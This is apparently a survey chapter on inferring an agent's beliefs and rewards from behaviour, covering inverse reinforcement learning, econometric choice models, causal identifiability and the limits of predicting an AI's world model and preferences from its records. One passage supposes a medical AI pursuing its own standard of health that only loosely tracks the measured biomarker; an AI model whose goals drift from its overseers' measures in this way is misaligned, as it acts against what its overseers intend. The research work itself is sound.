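Choice data can test these conditions only in part. If the experimenter accepts P0, the wife's two answers identify her conditional beliefs, and the experimenter can check P3 by seeing whether they differ. P0, P1 and P2 are assumptions about her real stakes and beliefs. No choices can confirm them, but some can show that at least one of them is false. If she had answered 0.80 and 0.60, for example, no weighted average of the two could equal the known 0.50. A second proxy provides the same kind of check as a second instrument in a market, because two valid proxies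 must give the same original belief.

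## Can long records of behaviour separate beliefs, goals and mistakes?

A bet shows how an agent weighs one uncertain event. A long record of behaviour provides much more evidence, because each choice changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one, and the same beliefs and goals have to explain every choice. But the record also contains mistakes, which an observer must tell apart from unusual beliefs and goals.

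### Rewards, beliefs and the softmax rule

Economists and computer scientists model such records as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's rewards count relative to this step's. The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. With unlimited data, an observer could learn the policy and the actual transition probabilities, but not the rewards, the discount factor or the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities.

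Two fields try to work backwards from the policy. Dynamic discrete choice, which arose in econometrics in the 1980s, infers people's preferences in order to predict how they would respond to a new tax or regulation. Inverse reinforcement learning began around 2000 and infers a reward that engineers can use to train a machine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and show that they use nearly the same mathematics. Each action has a long-run value

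Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, and the agent follows the softmax rule

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. When σ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as σ grows, its choices approach pure chance.

Economists derive the softmax rule by assuming that the agent always picks the best action but has reasons that vary from day to day and are hidden from the observer. Machine learning researchers derive the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for randomising. A commuter who skips the train one morning may have had a headache or may have acted at random, and an observer can't tell which from a record that fits the rule.

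### Different rewards, same policy

Suppose a traveller wakes each morning either at home or in town. He can stay where he is or take the train to the other place, and the trains always run. Let β = 0.5 and σ = 1, and consider two sets of rewards:

| | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stays | 0 | 0 |
| At home, takes the train | −3 | 2 |
| In town, stays | 5 | 0 |
| In town, takes the train | 2 | −8 |

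The first traveller likes town and dislikes trains. The second doesn't care where he is, but enjoys the ride into town and hates the ride home. Solving the equations shows that both take the train on 69 per cent of the mornings they wake at home, and stay in town on 99.9 per cent of the mornings they wake there.

The second set of rewards comes from the first through the formula

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

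with h equal to 0 at home and 10 in town. The traveller collects a discounted bonus for reaching town and gives it back when he next acts there, so his total reward along any path changes only by an amount that depends on where he started. Any function h works. An observer could even take the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward, which, as Rawat and Rust point out, fits the behaviour perfectly and explains nothing.

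The difference matters when conditions change. If the railway starts taking everyone home from town each night, whatever they choose, the first traveller will go to town on 34 per cent of mornings and the second on 78 per cent. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour under the old timetable can ignore the ambiguity. This helps explain why inverse reinforcement learning can be useful without identifying rewards. Google researchers, for example, fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

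An observer who knows the discount factor and what the traveller believes about trains can recover the rewards in two ways. One is to assume the reward for a single action in each state, such as zero for staying put, and calculate the others, though a wrong assumption would fit the record just as well. The other is to watch the traveller under both timetables. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that rewards can be identified up to a constant from behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities.

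### When beliefs are unknown too

Most work in both fields assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the actual frequencies. Without this assumption, a third traveller joins the equivalence class. He thinks the train reaches town only half the time and otherwise leaves him at home, but he minds the outward ride less than the first traveller does. At home, the log odds that a traveller takes the train are

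−c + βqD

where c is how much he minds the ride, q is his probability of arriving and D is the extra value of waking up in town, about 7.6 in this example. The first traveller has c = 3 and q = 1, which gives 0.82. The third has c = 1.09 and q = 0.5, which also gives 0.82. If their other rewards are equal, D is the same for both and they make the same choices in both places.

A record of a hundred punctual journeys would be evidence that the trains are reliable, but not that the traveller expects them to be. He could still doubt them, since people do hold beliefs that differ from the evidence. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) cites surveys in which people's expectations of how long they would live differed substantially from actuarial statistics.

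The traveller's policy consists of two probabilities, one for each place. To explain it, an observer must choose values for nine unknowns: four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor.

### Planners and rewards

So far every traveller has pursued his goals competently, given his beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because an AI that learns human values by watching people has to allow for human error. They describe a person as a pair (P, R), where R is a reward function and P is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if P(R) = π.

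They also give the observer complete knowledge of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, every reward function is compatible with π, because the planner could be one that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Three simple pairs always fit:

- a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
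- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1.

The third pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward. For any planner P, define −P as the planner that does with a reward R what P would do with −R. Then −P applied to −R gives the same policy as P applied to R. A fully rational person who wants something is therefore observationally equivalent to a fully anti-rational person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. Observing the person in more environments, which helped with the travellers, doesn't help here, because the negated pair gives the same actions in every environment.

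When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs above can be built from π with a few extra lines of code, so they are almost as simple as a compatible pair can be. Flipping the signs of a sensible planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the sensible pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

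This argument requires a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the correct pair as a single character, but they would already need to know the correct pair. Measuring running time as well as program length does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They note how much detail a full account of human bias would need, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. If it is false, the sensible pair is about as simple as they are, and simplicity still gives no reason to choose it over them or over its opposite.

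### From preferences to beliefs

The theorem concerns preferences. Everything else, including false beliefs, is part of the planner, and the proof does not address recovering those beliefs. We can extend the theorem to beliefs by splitting the planner into a set of beliefs B and a decision procedure D, so that the policy is D(B, R). Some procedure outputs π whatever B and R it is given. If the observer places no restriction on the procedure, the identified set for the agent's beliefs therefore contains every possible belief.

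Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same action, even when the decision procedure is fully rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that loses only if Bob has a pair of tens in his hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

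Suppose $100 is at stake and folding is worth nothing to Alice. If she wants money and gives herself a 0.8 chance of winning, calling is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If she wants Bob to have the money and gives herself a 0.2 chance, calling is still worth 60, because she gives Bob a 0.8 chance of winning. Both Alices maximise expected reward by calling, but they have opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win.

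Showing Alice both hands before she decides would distinguish these two explanations, if the observer assumes that she believes what she sees and acts to get what she wants. Without that assumption, her behaviour would also fit an anti-rational Alice, who acts against what she wants. Asking her would not be enough on its own to distinguish the explanations, because her reply is one more action to be explained by a model of how she plans.

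### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. To do so, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they specify what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable attempt to achieve it. An observer who assumes that people usually do what they think will get them what they want thereby rules out the anti-rational planner. The theorem shows only that support for this assumption must come from outside the record of behaviour, which is no reason to doubt it.

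It is hard to choose assumptions that are neither too weak nor too strong. Perfect rationality is plainly too strong an assumption for people. Many researchers assume instead that people are rational apart from random noise, but human errors are often systematic, and an observer who expects only noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Another proposal treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, which would at least indicate which planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard to do in practice. The version that explains biases by the environments in which humans evolved also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not.

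Evidence beyond behaviour could also help. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it computes its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's betting. That would distinguish the two explanations, provided the observer had correctly identified what the program's variables represent, since a variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else.

### Tasks with known goals

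An observer who knows an agent's reward can use its behaviour to study its beliefs. In the train example, suppose someone promises the traveller a single gift, worth 2 units of reward, if he wakes in town tomorrow. This raises the log odds of taking the train by 0.5 × 2 × q. The traveller who trusts the trains now takes one with probability 0.86, and the one who expects half of them to fail does so with probability 0.79. This comparison assumes that the gift is worth the same to both travellers, and the same assumption caused problems for bets.

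In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that a professional tennis player serving in a game wants only to win it, so they set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could then estimate how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. They concluded that players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

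*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this idea into a general method. The experimenter knows the rewards, and the method looks for beliefs about what each action does that would make the person's choices close to optimal. A single task isn't enough, because if someone is steering towards one target, an observer can explain everything they do by supposing they think every button leads straight there. With many targets, the same beliefs about the buttons must explain movement in many directions.

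In one simulation, an artificial user had to steer a point to various targets. The controls changed the point's acceleration, but the user acted as though they set its velocity directly and inertia did not exist. The method correctly identified both errors from 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets. The researchers knew the answer because they had programmed the user's beliefs.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine sites. Most players crashed often. Their play best fit the belief that the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces. The researchers used this result to build an assistant that worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that outcome. Players landed successfully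 more often and crashed less often with its help. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is weaker evidence about belief than the simulation, since nobody knows what the players thought. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who behave this way may understand the true physics but plan with a simpler version because they lack the mental capacity to plan with the true one. The method would then have identified the model they used for planning, which could differ from what they would accept as true.

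### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

These experiments depended heavily on known rewards. Reddy and colleagues report that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that it then usually failed to find the correct beliefs. They also tested an existing algorithm that estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time. It recovered rewards better than chance but much less accurately than their own method, which first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on new tasks.

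In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tried to infer both the beliefs and the goals of a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give unreliable clues about whether a box contains any. The animal incurs one penalty for walking between the boxes and another for opening one, and it holds mistaken beliefs about how quickly food comes and goes. The researchers assumed that it acted almost optimally given those beliefs, and estimated the beliefs and penalties from 5,000 time steps.

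Wu and colleagues' estimates were close to the true values, but the errors followed a pattern. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and last longer than the real one did, which should have made it open boxes more often, but a higher estimated cost of opening a box cancelled this out. A simulated animal with the fitted values chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between openings. The researchers attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with a longer record. If so, the beliefs can be identified in principle, but errors that offset each other in this way are the hardest to correct with more data.

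Psychologists face a similar problem when they study perception. In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears a noisy stimulus and estimates its duration or speed. A Bayesian observer model explains the estimate by combining a prior (what the person expected before the stimulus), the amount of sensory noise and a loss function (how much each size of error matters to them). Someone who consistently overestimates durations may expect long ones, or may mind underestimating more than overestimating. Making the stimulus clearer need not distinguish these explanations, because with a normal prior and normal noise, some asymmetric loss function produces a bias that shrinks at exactly the same rate as the bias from a shifted prior.

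In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) developed a way to check which of these components an experiment can recover. For judgements of duration, they found that some experimental designs removed much more of the ambiguity than others. For judgements of speed, in a model where people expect slow movement, the recovered components were fairly robust. A researcher can run this check before collecting data and change the design if two quite different observers would give nearly the same responses.

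### Using change over time

If an agent's tastes and beliefs stay fixed as its remaining time shortens, changes in its behaviour can reveal what it expects. An and colleagues apply this to women's decisions about paid work. In the final year of a woman's career, choosing between working and staying at home no longer affects her future income, so her choice depends only on her tastes. In earlier years, it also depends on how she expects working to affect her later income.

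A simplified example with two income levels shows the calculation. Suppose that in the final year 50 per cent of low-income women and 88 per cent of high-income women work. If we set the reward for staying at home to zero, the softmax rule with σ = 1 gives a value of −log 0.50 = 0.69 for entering that year on a low income and −log 0.12 = 2.12 for entering it on a high one. Now suppose that 60 per cent of low-income women worked the year before. Their log odds of working were then 0.41, compared with 0 in the final year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference must satisfy

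0.41 = 0.95 × (2.12 − 0.69) × d

where d is how much they think working raises their chance of a high income next year. This gives d = 0.30.

This answer depends on the convention about staying at home. If a year at home and a year at work are each actually worth 1 unit more on a high income than on a low one, the final-year choices don't change but d falls to 0.18. Longer records avoid the problem, because constant tastes cancel out when the observer subtracts one year's log odds from the next. An and colleagues prove that with J income levels, 2J consecutive years are enough to identify beliefs. The observer must also know the discount factor, the distribution of the women's private reasons and what they believe about one action at one income level. The choice probabilities must vary enough between years, which the observer can check in the data.

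They applied the method to American survey data on 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 and found that those on low incomes were too optimistic about their incomes rising. With accurate expectations, women on low and medium incomes would have been more likely to work, and those on high incomes less likely. In simulations where agents held false beliefs, assuming rational expectations produced errors of 22 to 40 per cent in the estimated rewards, and increasing the sample from 300 people to 2,500 did not reduce these errors.

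The approach assumes that behaviour changes between years only because the women have less time ahead of them. But between the ages of 39 and 60, many women's children leave home, and some women fall ill or start caring for their parents. If these changes affect how much they want to work, the method will wrongly count the effects as evidence about expectations. It also assumes that the women learn nothing about their income prospects over two decades.

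In a model with no final period, the agent's future never gets shorter, so its behaviour in a given state stays constant and there are no such differences to use. In that case, An and colleagues need another variable that affects rewards linearly, changes independently of the other variables and follows a pattern the agent already understands correctly.

### Beliefs about rivals

Companies' decisions depend on what they expect their competitors to do. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) studies what an economist can learn about these expectations from the decisions, without assuming that the expectations are correct. Its main tool is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects one firm's costs or revenue but has no direct effect on other firms' profits. If a bakery changes its plans when its rival's rent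 goes up, and the rent affects the bakery only through what the rival does, the change must reflect what the bakery expects the rival to do.

Suppose the bakery is deciding whether to open in a number of towns, and would earn m alone but m − k if the rival opened too. If it believes the rival will open with probability b, its expected profit is m − kb. An economist who knows how the bakery's private costs vary can work out this expected profit from how often the bakery opens. Suppose the expected profit is 4, 5 and 7 in towns where the rival's rent is low, medium and high, and the rival actually opens in 80, 50 and 20 per cent of those towns. The rival's opening rate falls by 30 percentage points each time, so if the bakery's beliefs were accurate, its expected profit would rise by equal amounts. Instead it rises by 1 and then by 2, so the bakery must be wrong about the rival in at least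 one kind of town.

The economist cannot tell which without knowing more. If the bakery is right about towns with low and high rents, then k = 5 and m = 8, and it must think the rival has a 60 per cent chance of opening where rents are medium. The economist might instead be able to estimate k directly from data on prices and sales. That would identify the differences between the bakery's beliefs in the three kinds of town, and knowing m as well would identify the beliefs themselves.

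Such errors are most likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. Aguirregabiria cites studies that found biased or widely varying beliefs among firms after the deregulation of American telecommunications and in the early years of Britain's fast-food industry. The exclusion restriction may fail in such settings. A rise in the rival's rent may reflect growing demand across the town, which would raise the bakery's profits directly and make it more likely to open even if its expectations about the rival have not changed.

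## Does behaviour in known conditions show what a model expects in new ones?

After using an AI for a year, a hospital knows which treatments the AI recommends under its usual conditions. If the hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug, the AI's recommendations will depend on what it expects that drug to do. That expectation is part of the AI's world model, but it may not have affected any earlier recommendation. Two AIs could therefore make identical recommendations all year and then disagree once the hospital introduces the second drug. Causal inference, the study of what data can show about causes, lets an observer calculate how much the old records reveal about such a disagreement.

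### Seeing and doing

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a *structural causal model* as a set of latent background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for every other variable that sets its value from its direct causes and the background variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged.

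Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days. A lawn gets wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and on 15 per cent of the others. The lawn is then wet on 45 per cent of days, and it rains on 80 per cent of the days when the lawn is wet. Now take an absurd alternative in which wet lawns cause rain. The lawn is wet on 45 per cent of days, and this brings rain on 80 per cent of them, while rain falls on about 7 per cent of the days when the lawn is dry. Both models give every combination of rain and wetness the same probability. The same trick works for any two variables because, as Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out,

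P(a) P(b|a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a|b)

Hosing the lawn every morning would distinguish the two models. If rain wets the lawn, it would still rain on 40 per cent of days, but if wet lawns cause rain, it would rain on 80 per cent. Hosing would not rule out a third model, in which an unobserved weather front causes both the rain and the wetness. To test that, someone would have to make it rain and see whether the lawn got wet more often.

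An agent that takes an umbrella whenever it sees a wet lawn could hold any of these three models. We would learn more by watching it decide whether to hose the lawn during a drought.

### Which causal graphs are equivalent

With three or more variables, passive data can sometimes reveal the direction of a causal arrow. Suppose the lawn also has a sprinkler on a timer, which runs regardless of the weather. If rain and the sprinkler both wet the lawn, they are unrelated overall, but on days when the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. If instead the sprinkler wetted the lawn and the wet lawn caused rain, the sprinkler and rain would be related overall but unrelated once we knew whether the lawn was wet.

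Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same *v-structures*, the places where two arrows meet at a variable and their sources are not linked to each other. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls the graph without its arrowheads the skeleton, and notes that the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Recovering the class of equivalent graphs from data requires assuming that no two causal effects cancel out exactly and hide a link. Verma and Pearl cite a proof that exact cancellations have probability zero under reasonable conditions, though near-cancellations could still mislead someone with limited data.

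Experiments split these classes further. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, give a graphical test for whether two models agree on a given set of experiments as well as on passive data. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives a later version of the test, which treats each experiment as an extra variable with an arrow into whatever it changes. Two models agree if their enlarged graphs have the same skeletons and v-structures. For example, watering the lawn with a hose adds an arrow from the hose to the wet lawn. This creates a v-structure if rain wets the lawn, but not if the wet lawn causes rain, so the experiment distinguishes the two models.

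According to Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, an experimenter who can randomise any number of variables at once needs at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments to find all the causal relations among N variables. Randomising one variable at a time can take N − 1. For 16 variables, that is 5 experiments instead of 15, or 7 if the experimenter can randomise up to four at once. These counts assume no latent variables, feedback loops or selection effects in the sample, which is rarely safe to assume for a hospital or an economy.

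### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, doing covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that answers at a higher layer determine those below, since passive observation is an experiment in which nobody changes anything.

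Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one layer do not determine the answers at the layers above. "Almost all" means that if someone picked a model's parameters at random, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. More data or computing power does not help, but assumptions can. An observer who already knows that wet lawns do not cause rain, and that nothing else causes both, can predict the result of the hosing experiment from passive records. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many extra bits someone needs to specify the results of interventions after learning the passive distribution. In the lawn example, one bit is enough if only the direction of causation is unknown.

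The theorem limits what an AI can learn as well as what we can learn about it. If an AI's training data are compatible with two causal directions, it cannot learn from them which is right. Its world model may still include a direction, but an observer could not determine which one from the training data.

### A medical AI with two possible world models

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI acts as though it had a structural causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, with utility measured from 0 to 1. A belief is any probability the model implies, so this is belief in the world-model sense. They make no claim about the AI's internal workings.

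They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning its world model correctly predicts the results of every decision it could make in the environment where we have observed it. This would be reasonable for an AI that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer has the same information as the AI about those results, because the records include every decision the AI could make and its consequences. If the AI never tried a treatment, the records would contain no information about that treatment's effects.

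In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common groups, which nobody can observe directly. The observer sees each patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and whether the treatment worked. The hospital then introduces a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table gives two world models the AI might have. Each pair of numbers shows whether treatment 0 and treatment 1 would work for that group.

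| Group | Usual blood pressure | Results at usual pressure, both models | Results at pressure 1, model A | Results at pressure 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Under the usual conditions, models A and B make all the same predictions. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. Once the second drug arrives, an AI with model A will expect treatment 1 to work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, and will keep choosing treatment 1. An AI with model B will expect treatment 1 to work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, and will switch to treatment 0. Ten more years of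 records from before the second drug arrived would not show which model the AI had.

### Bounds on what the AI will prefer

The records do rule out some possibilities. Groups 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 0 works for one of these groups and treatment 1 for both. The other three groups, 60 per cent of patients, have never had a blood pressure of 1, so a grounded AI could expect either treatment to work for all of them or none of them. Its expected success rates must therefore lie in these ranges:

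treatment 0: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
treatment 1: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

This arithmetic also gave a range for the questions a model declined to answer. Here the missing data are the results of a treatment at a blood pressure the patient never had.

Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two expected utilities the AI's *preference gap*. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and an AI that believed model B would have this value. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither model in the table reaches that limit, but a third model would if treatment 1 worked for all the remaining patients and treatment 0 for none. Without any data, both limits would have been −1. The identified set for treatment 1's advantage runs from −0.4 to 0.8, and since it includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

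For a yes-or-no outcome, and an AI that sees no other information about the patient, their general result is simple. An observer can be sure that the AI will reject decision d* after an intervention that sets a variable to z if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the worst the AI could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from d*. If the inequality fails for every d, Bellot and colleagues can construct a world model that fits all the records and makes d* at least as good as the alternatives. So no analysis of the same records can rule out d* without further assumptions.

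Prediction is easier when the new conditions resemble common old ones. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 before the second drug, and that treatment 1 worked for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 50 per cent. With the drug, the AI must expect treatment 1 to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time and treatment 0 at most 55 per cent, so it will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about the other 10 per cent of patients.

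### More environments and vaguer changes

Records from several environments can narrow the range further. If the hospital plans to set both blood pressure and diet, and only 30 per cent of patients in ordinary wards already have the planned combination, the AI's expected success rate for each treatment could vary by up to 0.7. The range shrinks to 0.3 if the AI has also worked in a ward where everyone followed the planned diet and 70 per cent of patients had the planned blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from such partial experiments never widen the bounds, but the observer must assume that the AI is grounded in the additional environments too.

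If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the earlier records contain. For all the AI knows, the change could have reversed every patient's blood pressure. Nobody has seen how any patient responds at the opposite pressure, so a grounded AI could expect one treatment to cure everyone and the other to cure no one.

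Knowing something about the change makes the AI partly predictable again. In another version of the example, the hospital starts treating older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a blood pressure of 1. Both the AI and the observer know this figure, but not how else these patients differ. Among patients with a pressure of 1, treatment 1's advantage is now at least −0.55, and treatment 0's advantage could still be as low as −1. This method does not always find the narrowest possible range, so the true range might be narrower and the AI more predictable.

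### Does the AI think it is being fair or harmful?

Some questions about an AI's beliefs are about what would have happened to particular people if things had been different. Bellot and colleagues say an AI believes its decision is fair if it expects that people in one group would have done equally well had they belonged to another. Suppose a lending AI correctly expects 70 per cent of applicants in one group to do well. It could believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the same applicants would have done well in the other group, so the difference could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Because this range always has width 1 and includes zero, no record of the AI's behaviour can show that it considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even approximately fair.

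They also consider a different definition, the difference that changing a person's group would make if every other recorded characteristic were held fixed. Behaviour can rule out some values of this difference, but the limits they derive from a single environment always include zero, because the two groups together cannot make up more than the whole population.

Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. On the definition they use, treatment 1 harms a patient if it fails and treatment 0 would have worked. Their printed theorem bounds a different quantity, the probability that both treatments would work. Applying the same method to their definition of harm gives

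max{0, E₀ − E₁} ≤ harm ≤ min{E₀, 1 − E₁}

where E₀ and E₁ are the two success rates. Before the second drug, these are 0.4 and 0.6, so an AI that chooses treatment 1 could expect to harm anywhere from none of its patients to 40 per cent of them. Blood pressure readings taken before treatment reduce the upper limit to 20 per cent, because treatment 1 works for every patient whose pressure is 1. Running more trials of both treatments would not settle the matter, since no patient can have both a success and a failure with the same treatment, or reveal what the other treatment would have done at the same moment.

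### Testing the assumptions

An AI's world model will seldom match its environment exactly. If each probability it gives to an event under the usual conditions could be wrong by up to 0.1, the limits in the medical example widen. Bellot and colleagues estimated the new limits by sampling possible world models and got −0.55 and −0.88. Solving for the worst cases directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. The AI may also ignore small differences between decisions. In the example where 90 per cent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 was 0.17. If the AI ignored differences below 0.2, we could no longer be sure that it would choose treatment 1.

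The assumption about goals matters more. Suppose the hospital records whether a biomarker looks healthy, but the AI has learned to pursue its own standard of health, which usually agreed with the biomarker during training. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the preference gap could again be anything from −1 to 1. If the AI's standard is instead met at least 90 per cent of the time when the biomarker looks healthy, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. Even if the figure were 100 per cent, the limit for treatment 1 would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the AI might also count some patients with unhealthy biomarkers as successes. The observer needs the 90 per cent figure only for the old conditions, but cannot get it from the records of choices and biomarkers.

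Other assumptions can narrow the range. If patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 respond just as the others would at that pressure, treatment 1 will work for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The preference gap is then exactly 0.5. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version of this assumption, which also tightens their bounds. But the assumption must hold in the AI's world model, not just in reality. Grounding does not guarantee this, because it covers only the effects of the AI's own decisions. The hospital could tell the AI that the two kinds of patient are alike, but it would then have to assume that the AI believed it.

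The framework also leaves out feedback loops and error from small samples, and it assumes that the AI pursues expected utility. But a developer might have trained the AI never to prescribe a certain drug, whatever the benefit. Such an AI could violate the framework's predictions without having unusual beliefs about medicine.

### What competence reveals

Other results seem much more optimistic. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment. An observer can recover this model from the agent's decisions.

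The medical AI shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the hospital tells the AI that it will give the second drug to a random fraction q of patients, without saying which ones. Treatment 1's usual advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Under model B, its advantage among patients who get the drug is −0.4, so its overall advantage is

0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q

This reaches zero at q = 1/3. If the AI switches to treatment 0 when the fraction passes one third, the observer can calculate that its preference gap with the drug is −0.4. An AI with model A would never switch, so the observer would know that its gap with the drug was not negative, and could measure the gap by mixing the drug with some other change that makes the AI prefer treatment 0.

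Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of test with *local interventions*, which change one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant to it. They show that the best decisions under all mixtures of these interventions reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent cannot see. The observer must know the utility function, changes to the environment must be able to affect which decision is best, and the agent's decision must not alter the variables that determine its utility, though they expect this last condition can be relaxed. The theorem has exceptions only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

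The agent does not have to be perfect. If it loses a small amount of expected utility relative to the best policy, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that loss, and the recovered model may miss some weak causal links. Simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments showed the same pattern.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. For example, a robot can push a door, which opens with some fixed probability. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door should open more than k times, or at most k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If it prefers the first goal for every k up to 69 and the second from 70 onwards, it acts as though the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

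Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. Suppose an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal with up to n steps. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

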